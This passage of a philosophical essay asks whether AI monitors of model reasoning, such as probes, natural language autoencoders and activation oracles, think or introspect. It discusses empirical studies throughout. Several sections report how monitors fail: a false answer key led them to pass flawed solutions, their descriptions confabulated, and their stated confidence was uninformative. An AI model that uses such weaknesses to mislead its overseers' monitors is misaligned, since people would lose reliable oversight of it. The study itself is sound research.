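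Facchin replies that the danger is exaggerated. Adams and Aizawa fear operationalism, the view that a scientific term means no more than the result of a measurement. On this view, "the water is at 60 °C" means roughly that a thermometer in the water would read 60. People who can't define cognition needn't accept any such theory of meaning. They don't have to become behaviourists either, because the lack of a definition doesn't favour one research tradition over another, and they can still build models of what happens inside a system.

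These are good replies to the charge of operationalism, but they address over-attribution only indirectly, because a researcher can reject operationalism and still mistake a shortcut for thinking. Buckner's theory protects better against this mistake, since it requires several kinds of flexibility and a mechanism that explains them.

Adams and Aizawa's charge that researchers find cognition in too many places is hard to prove, because it depends on a mark of the cognitive that their critics reject. More specific mistakes are easier to prove. For example, Yeadon and colleagues showed, without needing a definition of cognition, that monitors were often comparing answers when they appeared to be checking arguments.

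### When it helps to treat the monitor as a believer

Dennett's test for beliefs doesn't need a definition of cognition either. He distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, a person reasons from the system's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will do what its makers built it to do, as people usually do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

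For Dennett, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and better than the alternatives do. A lectern fails this test because everyone can already predict that it will stay where it is without assuming that it wants to.

The counting version fails for the same reason at its first four stages. If the score at step 412 is 0.91, we can predict an alarm by saying that the monitor believes the step is faulty, but we can also predict it from the fact that 0.91 is above the alarm threshold of 0.80. The log and the comparisons with outcomes, added at stages 2 and 3, don't yet affect the alarms. At stage 4, the monitor makes its forecast by averaging the last few scores. Anyone who knows this can calculate the forecast exactly, which they couldn't do by assuming only that the forecast will be sensible.

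At stage 5 the intentional stance becomes somewhat useful. Suppose an update to the monitored model raises the false alarm rate to 5%. A person who knows only that the monitor "wants" a rate below 2% can predict that it will raise its threshold until the rate falls below 2%. But someone who knows the program's rule can predict both that result and every adjustment along the way.

The stance can also mislead. If a second update made all the scores run low, a monitor that wanted to catch faults while staying under 2% would lower its threshold again. The counting version has only a rule for raising the threshold, so it would leave it unchanged and miss faults it could have caught. Anyone who had treated it as a sensible believer would have wrongly predicted that it would lower the threshold.

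For the language-model version, the stance is useful from stage 1. Nobody can predict the monitor's score for a step by working through billions of weights, and knowing that it reads and scores steps isn't enough to predict the score either. A person can do better by reading the step and asking what a competent reviewer would conclude. At stage 5, she might predict that the monitor will lower its threshold after the second update, or that it will ignore a batch of outcomes once someone has noted in the log that the tests were broken.

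These predictions could fail. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, a prediction that the monitors would flag exactly the flawed solutions would have been only somewhat more accurate than guessing when the monitors had no answer key. In some cases, such as when the researchers supplied a false key, it would have been more useful to know that the monitors tended to compare answers.

The language-model version may also pass partly because people understand it so poorly. If researchers found a short and accurate description of how its network reaches a score, the intentional stance might lose its advantage, even though the monitor had not changed. Dennett answered this kind of worry by arguing that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, which a predictor can miss however much physics she knows. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker placing an order but would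 miss that many other movements, such as telephoning instead of typing, would have placed the same order.

By this standard, the monitor has beliefs if it reaches sensible verdicts by many different routes, regardless of who is watching. But a huge lookup table that copied the monitor's outputs would show the same pattern. Anyone who agrees with Block that such a table doesn't think would also need to examine how the system works.

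### What researchers measure instead

People who build and test AI systems can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of cognition. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose five criteria for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1. A tester runs an agent on a task, changes one thing about the task, and runs the agent again to see what difference the change makes. The criteria apply to any system whose whole run a tester can observe, including the example monitor.

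| Criterion | What it measures | How a tester can check | Counting version at stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Whether responses change when relevant context does, and only then | Edit relevant and irrelevant details | Probably low, since it follows the same routine at every step |
| Temporal continuity | Whether the system keeps a consistent and updated record | Add facts that contradict earlier ones | Partial, since it keeps a full log but can't notice a contradiction |
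| Multimodal coordination | Whether combining sources or tools works better than the best one alone | Remove sources or tools | Absent, since it has one source |
| Adaptive interaction | Whether the system changes its strategy after feedback | Introduce different kinds of error | Low, since it has only one response |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Whether the system tracks its own reliability and acts on it | Vary the difficulty and include impossible tasks | Partial, since it tracks and limits its false alarms |

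A single total can mislead, as the first criterion shows. Suppose the language-model version keeps its verdict on 95 of 100 steps after a tester renames a variable, but changes it on only 40 of 100 sound steps after she inserts a fault. Its average score is 67.5%, even though it misses most of the inserted faults. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 100% on the harmless edits and 0% on the faults.

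Upreti and colleagues connect their criteria to Dennett's test. They suggest that attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behavior only if the system scores highly on context sensitivity and temporal continuity, and that attributing desires to it helps only if it scores highly on adaptive interaction. The counting version's low scores are consistent with its failing Dennett's test.

Upreti and colleagues have not yet run their tests, and their profiles of typical agents are estimates. But they do report results from MIRROR, an existing test of metacognition that covered sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models consistently failed to predict their own performance when they had to combine information about their separate abilities. In other research, models' stated confidence correlated with whether they were right. Models may therefore have useful information about their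 own reliability and still fail to use it when choosing what to do. The counting version, by contrast, has very little information about itself but uses it when choosing what to do.

Burnell and colleagues give a broader list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities, monitoring (including noticing errors and judging how likely an answer is to be right), and control (including correcting errors).

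Burnell and colleagues propose giving an AI system the same unpublished tasks as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's result for each cognitive faculty would be the percentage of people it outperformed. Their published profiles describe hypothetical systems, partly because good tests are scarce. In March 2026, they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

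Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledge that this can make the results harder to interpret. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, its answer shows how well it searches, not how much it remembers. The same problem applies to the language-model version of the monitor, which might do well on a memory test because it can reread its log, even though its network has learned nothing from the job.

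Neither set of tests can establish that a system is cognitive, and Upreti and colleagues leave open whether a system that scores well understands anything. How strongly a score counts as evidence depends on which view of cognition someone holds. A functionalist who requires breadth would take a strong profile across all ten faculties as very good evidence of cognition. An enactivist would learn nothing from that profile about whether the system had anything at stake. Someone who requires non-derived content would be more interested in the effects of changing one detail at a time, which could help show what an internal state represents.

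The scores could be most useful for testing Buckner's idea that cognition is a cluster. If different abilities improved together across many AI systems, and damage to one mechanism weakened several of them, the abilities would probably have a common cause. A system can be better at some things than others and still improve at all of them together, so the "jagged" abilities that Burnell and colleagues describe in current systems don't refute the idea. If engineers could add or remove each ability without affecting the rest, as they can in the counting version, there would be much less reason to group them under one word.

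## Whether watching another system's thinking takes thinking

In the counting version of the example monitor, an engineer can add or remove monitoring like any other part. But monitoring someone's thinking seems to take a good deal of thinking. A teacher has to follow a proof to mark it, and a person who doesn't know the rules of chess can't say where a player's plan went wrong. One argument for calling monitors cognitive generalises from such cases. It holds that a monitor must understand what a system is doing to judge how it is thinking. Understanding is a kind of cognition, so any monitor of cognition must be cognitive.

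Few people would deny that understanding is a kind of cognition, so the argument depends on whether monitoring requires it, and the simplest monitors seem to work without it.

### A weighted sum that detects mistakes

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to tell whether a model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer. If **h** is the activation at the end of the reasoning, the probe's estimate of the probability of an error is

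*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **w** is the list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 and a constant of −1. The total would be 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, which σ converts to a probability of 65%. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

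Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe's weights on each model's solutions to 100 maths problems. They then measured how often a wrong solution got a higher score than a right one, using a measure called AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On 200 new problems it was 0.95 for a model with 3 billion parameters and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The 3-billion-parameter model's own confidence ratings were much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. On 18 problems that this model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the probe's average score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe wasn't just picking out hard problems.

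Yet computing a weighted sum doesn't amount to understanding algebra. The probe can't show which step failed, and it was a poor guide to what to do about a failure. When Yuan and colleagues used it to choose among 12 solutions to each problem, the model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also describes a probe whose scores were much closer to how often the answers were right than a model's stated confidence was, but which was poor at selecting answers. Yuan and colleagues compare their probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it. The comparison also fits the probe's lack of understanding, because a thermometer works without any knowledge of medicine.

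A defender of the argument can reply that the understanding lies in the watched model, whose reasoning left traces in the activation, and in the people who decided what the probe should look for. On this view, the probe is only an instrument, and the real monitor is whoever uses it. But the training labels came from comparing final answers with an answer key, which takes very little understanding of mathematics, and a trained probe can raise alarms with nobody present. The reply works better for tasks that a probe can't do. A probe detects only what someone chose before training it, and it can't explain its output.

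### Turning activations into sentences

People who investigate a model often don't know which question to ask, and natural language autoencoders don't require one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the watched model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of the activation. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

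Training then improves both copies. The verbaliser gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to produce closer reconstructions. Without preparation the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. A penalty for drifting from that style helps keep the descriptions in readable English.

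The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average activation and E means the average over many cases. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The early training on summaries gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce.

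In one case study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. To check, the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

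The description of the couplet also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Such confabulation is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this rate in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) by adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

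### A monitor copied from the model it watches

The verbaliser has the same design as the watched model and starts with the same weights, so before retraining it has an equally good claim to be cognitive. A functionalist who gives the watched model credit for the range of things it can do must give the copy equal credit, and if the watched model's states have content of their own, so do the copy's. An enactivist would reject both models' claims. This doesn't show that either is cognitive, but anyone who calls the watched model a thinker and the verbaliser a mere instrument has to point to something that retraining changed.

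Retraining can change very little of a model. The activation oracles tested in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) share all their weights with the models they monitor, except for small add-ons. Retraining can also give a copy abilities that the original lacks. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of the writers of some English essays. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given a verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's writing got steadily worse during training. The reconstructor is a less faithful copy because it keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, typically about the first two-thirds of the network.

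None of this shows that monitoring requires thinking. A historian who weighs parcels for a living is still a thinker, but the job doesn't require knowledge of history. Developers may use a copy of a capable model as the monitor because it is convenient, and the copy may use only a fraction of its abilities to describe an activation.

### Pointing to a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, doubt that the verbaliser's descriptions are explanations. Suppose the verbaliser describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating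 the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

Researchers have to change an internal state to test what it does. Šekrst and Geld's model case is a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas seemed to be active as the model worked out the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misunderstood the feature, the experiment could have revealed the mistake.

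In the rabbit experiment, changing the description changed the rhyme, which is evidence that some descriptions capture what a state does, however the verbaliser came to write them. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result doesn't refute their view, because the new words simply picked out a different activation, and the researchers learned what it did by watching the model's output rather than from the reconstruction score. This is a fair point about the score, but the experiment still supports the accuracy of some descriptions.

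*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* directly tests how much the descriptions distinguish, using a released autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. When the alternatives were descriptions of activations from other conversations, the judge picked the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. That result, from 35 cases, is about one and a half standard errors above guessing. The false claims were also about the conversation, which anyone can check, so the test doesn't show how the autoencoder would do on claims about the model's processing.

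Bazzani and Mossing found a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness. Reconstruction kept improving as training continued, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible way the model had solved a maths problem.

A good reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser understands what a state does. But a monitor could misunderstand what it monitors and still be cognitive, because people also misdescribe mental states, including their own. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. They were thinking, even though their explanations were wrong.

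### Whether an oracle knows when it is wrong

People who understand a subject usually have some sense of when they are guessing. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether this is also true of four activation oracles with between 8 and 27 billion parameters, using Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word game. Each oracle read activations from 20 versions of a watched model, each with a different secret word. The researchers used 100 prompts for the watched model and three ways of asking the oracle for the word, which gave 6,000 cases per oracle.

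The researchers compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence. In this table, AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 again means no better than guessing.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Accuracy of the answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" when asked how confident it is | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
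| Probability the oracle gives to the word it wrote | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of each word on a list of the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, but their written confidence numbers did not. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Most wrong answers were generic words, such as "secret" or "password", that weren't on the list of candidates. When the researchers scored the listed words in those cases, the right word ranked first between a third and a half of the time.

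The list makes the task easier, so results obtained with it don't show what an oracle could do without help. But even without the list, an oracle's probabilities and repeated answers contained information about its reliability that its written confidence left out. A functionalist would not yet call this self-evaluation, because the information had little effect on the oracle's written confidence and researchers had to extract it with a simple calculation. Asking an oracle how sure it is therefore reveals very little about whether it understood the activation.

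### Checking the argument or only the answer

The monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested often compared answers, which takes hardly any thought, even though judging an argument looks like the kind of monitoring most likely to take thought. Three leading models wrote the 237 solutions, of which 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning. A rule that only compared each final answer with the answer key would score a balanced accuracy of 0.888, well above the monitors' average of 0.796 when they had the same key.

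On the solutions with right answers, the monitors did only slightly better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the key and 0.597 with it. These figures slightly understate how well the monitors did, because only two of the 24 flawed solutions in this group had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. The rest contained errors that were corrected later in the solution or made no difference, and a sensible reader might have excused some of them.

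Some monitors evidently followed the reasoning. Without the key, Claude Fable 5 reached 0.844 on the full set. On average, the monitors named the exact first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 8% if they had flagged the same solutions and picked a step at random.

These successes were fragile, however. In 177 cases, a monitor without the key had found exactly the right step. When the same monitors were given the same solutions with a key that certified the wrong answer as correct, they passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Given the true answer, they passed only two. More capable monitors were also misled. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no key, but only 19% when the key said those answers were correct. A person might also defer to a key that she had reason to trust, but her verdict would then be poor evidence that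 she had followed the argument, and the same is true of the monitors' verdicts.

### The regress of monitors

The claim that monitoring takes thinking leads to an infinite regress when combined with the claim that thinking takes monitoring. If a process is cognitive only when a cognitive system monitors it, then that system's own processes need another cognitive monitor, which needs another in turn, so no thinking could ever begin.

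The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used an argument of this form in his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind* against the idea that people act intelligently only if they first think about what to do. People can also think about what to do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required an earlier act of thinking, that act would require another, and nobody could ever start. Ryle raised a similar objection to the idea that people are conscious of every mental act through a further act of inner observation. Either the series of observations never ends, or some mental act goes unobserved, in which case being observed can't be what makes an act mental.

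The regress rules out a definition that requires every cognitive system to have a cognitive monitor. It doesn't refute the claim that monitors of cognition must be cognitive, because that claim still allows many systems to think with nothing monitoring them.

In the 1970s Dennett explained how a theory of the mind could mention inner monitors without starting a regress. Psychologists often describe the mind as if it contained little people who read messages, compare them and make decisions. Dennett thought this was harmless as long as each little person was less capable than the whole the theory was trying to explain. A theorist can divide a clever system into a team of simpler ones, and divide each of those into simpler ones still, until the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them, such as reporting whether a number is over a limit.

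Dennett was describing parts inside a mind, but a chain of separate monitors can end in the same way. A language model might judge the watched system's reasoning, a tally might count the language model's false alarms, and a last check might compare the false alarm rate with 2%. The oracles are a real example of simple monitoring, since counting how many of an oracle's 20 answers agreed was a better guide to its reliability than its own written confidence. But simple monitors miss things, and counting can't expose a mistake that an oracle makes all 20 times.

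### What would settle the question

If probes count as monitors, not all monitoring of cognition takes thinking. But explaining a system's reasoning, or answering unanticipated questions about it, might still require understanding that reasoning. To test this, researchers need a way to measure understanding that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds.

One way to test a monitor is to check whether its explanations help someone predict how the watched model would respond to a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find odd behaviour and edit prompts until it found a cause. For example, a model misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then showed another language model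 the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a third tool for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6% of the time.

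This is evidence that current monitors of activations don't understand why a model behaves as it does. But Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case even a monitor that understood an activation perfectly would fail the test. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes the related point that probes can read a model's state accurately without being able to predict its behaviour.

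A fairer test would use states whose effects researchers had already established by changing them, as in the Dallas experiment. The monitor would have to describe what each state did, including states unlike any in its training, and say which of its descriptions were guesses. Consistent success would be good evidence of understanding for anyone who judges understanding by what a system can do, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks understanding also requires having something at stake.

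A monitor that passed the test would show only that understanding is one way to explain another system's reasoning. The narrower claim is that it is the only way, and the most informative experiment would be to try to pass the same test with something much simpler than a language model. If a collection of probes and stock phrases could pass, explaining another system's reasoning would take no more thought than detecting its mistakes.

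## Whether a system that monitors itself represents its own states

The monitors in the experiments so far judged other systems. At stage 5 the example monitor also counts its own false alarms. A system can respond to its own states without representing them, so this count may not show that the monitor has thoughts about its own thoughts. If it did have such thoughts, monitoring itself would seem a better sign of cognition than monitoring something else. Some philosophers hold that such thoughts are what make a mental state conscious.

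### Responding to a state and representing it

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. An activation's size is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For example, an activation made up of only the numbers 3 and 4 has size 5. If a researcher doubles both numbers, the size becomes 10, and a rule with a threshold of 8 prints the message.

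Nothing in the rule stands for tampering, even though the message is true and the researcher's tampering caused it. The rule would print the same message if an odd prompt had raised the size to 9, and it would work exactly as before if a programmer changed the message to "it is raining". Its state varies with the activation, much as a metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature. Singh and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher William Ramsey, which says that calling a state a representation should explain something that a plain account of causes and effects leaves out, and the rule's state fails that test.

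An ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Every language model uses its activations, so using them can't be enough for a model to represent its own states. A model relies on its internal state when it calls a film review positive, but nobody thinks it is reporting on that state.

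Singh and colleagues therefore set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on privileged access, drawing on internal states in a way nobody could match from the input alone. It must also come from a second-order representation, a state that represents something about another of the system's representations, such as "I guessed that answer".

Hunger is an example of privileged access. A person knows she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while other people have to go by what she does and says. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a language model's reports of its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Models sometimes report their temperature correctly after writing a sentence, but Siyuan Song and colleagues found in 2025 that the reports followed the sentence's style.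 When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. A different model could judge the temperature just as well from the same text.

A model's access to its own states is privileged only relative to some observer. The model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with a copy of the model and the same input could compute them too. Researchers usually have in mind an observer who sees the text going in and out but not the processing in between.

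A system could meet only the access condition. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the models did this better than other models with the same information. But a model might succeed by working out what it would say and basing its prediction on that, as a person can find out how she would end a sentence by ending it in her head. This method uses something an observer lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent any of its own states.

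### What psychologists learned from people and monkeys

Apparent self-knowledge has misled psychologists before. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't say why they did something. In one study, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about a situation often gave the same explanations as those who had experienced it. Both groups probably relied on common beliefs about why people do things, so the participants' explanations were not evidence of privileged access to their own minds.

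Animals can't give reasons, so researchers let them opt out of hard trials. David Smith and colleagues had monkeys judge whether a pattern of dots was dense or sparse, with a third response that skipped the trial. The monkeys mostly skipped borderline patterns. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, chose between a memory test and a guaranteed but less appealing reward. They did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, as if they knew when they remembered.

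The philosopher Peter Carruthers replied in 2008 that such animals need only beliefs and desires of different strengths. When a pattern is borderline, a monkey believes only weakly that it is dense, so it is only weakly drawn to the "dense" response and skips instead. This requires a belief about the dots but no belief about that belief.

A simple program shows how this could work. It classifies patterns as dense or sparse from a noisy reading. Dense and sparse patterns are equally common and have true values of +1 and −1. The reading is the true value plus noise, which is 0 on 40% of trials, +1 or −1 on 20% each, and +2 or −2 on 10% each. The program answers "dense" if the reading is positive and "sparse" if it is negative, and it picks at random if the reading is 0. Its confidence is the absolute value of the reading.

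| Confidence | Trials out of 100 | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 or 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |

The program's confidence averages 1.375 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. If it skips every trial with a reading of 0, its accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%. Hampton found the same kind of improvement in monkeys. If the reading were the strength of a memory, the program could do the same in a memory test. Yet the program has only one reading, which is about the pattern, and uses it twice.

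Standard measures of metacognition don't rule out such a program. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that divides how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones by how well they do the task. This stops people from getting credit for metacognition just because they are good at the task. But the program would still score well, because its confidence uses all the evidence behind its answer.

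People often know that they have hit the wrong key as soon as they press it. The program can't do this, because its answer and its confidence come from the same reading, and it never gives an answer that that reading makes more likely wrong than right. In 2017 Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw explained the human ability with a model in which confidence draws on partly separate information and estimates how the decision came about. Evidence that arrives just after a choice could explain some of these cases more simply, so behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues point out that progress in the debate about animals eventually required recordings of brain activity as well.

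### Predicting and controlling activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a running score of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave language models short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour. They picked a direction in the space of the model's possible activations, measured how far each sentence moved the activation along it, and labelled the sentence 0 or 1 accordingly. After seeing a series of labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

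The models' predictions improved with more examples. They were best for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse for directions that had no clear meaning and accounted for little of the variation in activations. Even the best fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activity, which they call a "metacognitive space".

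A model could also get the labels right by noticing that the sentences labelled 1 describe good behaviour. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before computing the direction, so that it no longer had a moral meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label. For the direction that accounted for most variation, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. These classifiers did at least as well as the models.

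They found the same weakness in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The study examined conflicts between what a model knows and what a prompt tells it, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Models had to predict which of three levels their belief in the true answer would fall into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome" in this example) was right 50% of the time.

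Neither experiment establishes privileged access, because these controls remove the reason for thinking that the models introspected. The models may still have done so, since a model can reach the same answer with or without introspection.

Li and colleagues also asked models to change their activations. When models wrote their own sentences to match a label, their activations moved clearly in the right direction, but a model writing a kind sentence will have the activations that go with kind sentences anyway. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller. Aoki and colleagues argue that even this smaller effect may come from the model planning the sentence it would have written.

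Their own version removes the clues. A model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns and receives a score from 0 to 100 after each. It is told to raise the score but not what the score measures. A probe computes the score from the model's activations, using a property such as how positive the sentence seems. In some sessions the score rises when the activation is more positive, in others when it is more negative, and in others the score is random. Because the sentence never changes, the model can succeed only by changing how it processes the words.

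Aoki and colleagues ran this test on four models, using three sets of about 250 sentences each. They compared activations, and what the models said about the sentence, between sessions that rewarded opposite changes. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, which is more than chance would produce. Every effect was small, with a standardized effect size below 0.5. Results also varied between models. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6. In the sentiment test, activations at the middle layer became more positive whatever the score rewarded, even when the score was random.

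This is a fair test of privileged access, and the models mostly failed it. But failing to control a state is only weak evidence that a system can't detect it, since a person can feel her heart racing without being able to slow it down. Success wouldn't have established a second-order representation either, because a system can shift a state by trial and error without representing it.

### Detecting an injected thought

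In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct approach, called concept injection. Researchers find a pattern for "bread" by taking a model's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activation for many other words. They then add this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one.

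The text contains no sign of the injection, so this experiment meets the condition of privileged access by design. It is less clear whether it meets the other condition, because "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same occasions in Lindsey's trials. A model that could detect only unusualness would therefore have given the same answers.

Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition. They left the model's activations unchanged and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, such as sushi, and had to relate everything to it. When the model could report only an injection or nothing, Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and on 48.5% of gaslight trials.

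The models also did badly when they had a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of injections and attributed another 38% to the prompt. These figures slightly understate its ability, because when it noticed anything, it reported an injection 52% of the time if there had been one and 38% of the time if there had been only a strange prompt. But results varied so much between concepts that this difference is hard to rely on.

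The gaslight instructions were in the prompt, so a model could have passed this part of the test just by reading them. Models that failed may therefore have misunderstood the question or preferred one answer, as some clearly did. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from. A person may know that she feels dizzy without knowing whether the heat or the wine caused it. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that these models specifically recognise tampering, but it leaves open whether they represent their states in some less specific way.

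### Tracing the mechanism

Self-reports can come about in different ways, so some researchers have studied how models produce them. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied concept injection in Gemma 3 27B and found two groups of features involved. "Gate" features make the model answer "No" by default. Earlier in the processing, hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond to changes in a particular direction and suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model reports an injection.

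To test this account, the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates the values they take during an injection, without injecting anything, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The researchers also took pairs of easily detected concepts and added the difference between the two patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which couldn't happen if the answer were controlled by a push towards "Yes" along a single direction.

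Before the later stages of training, the model reported injections about 42% of the time whether or not there had been one. It then learned to tell the difference through training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. Learned responses such as refusal can also hide what a model can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A low score on a self-report test may therefore understate a model's access to its states.

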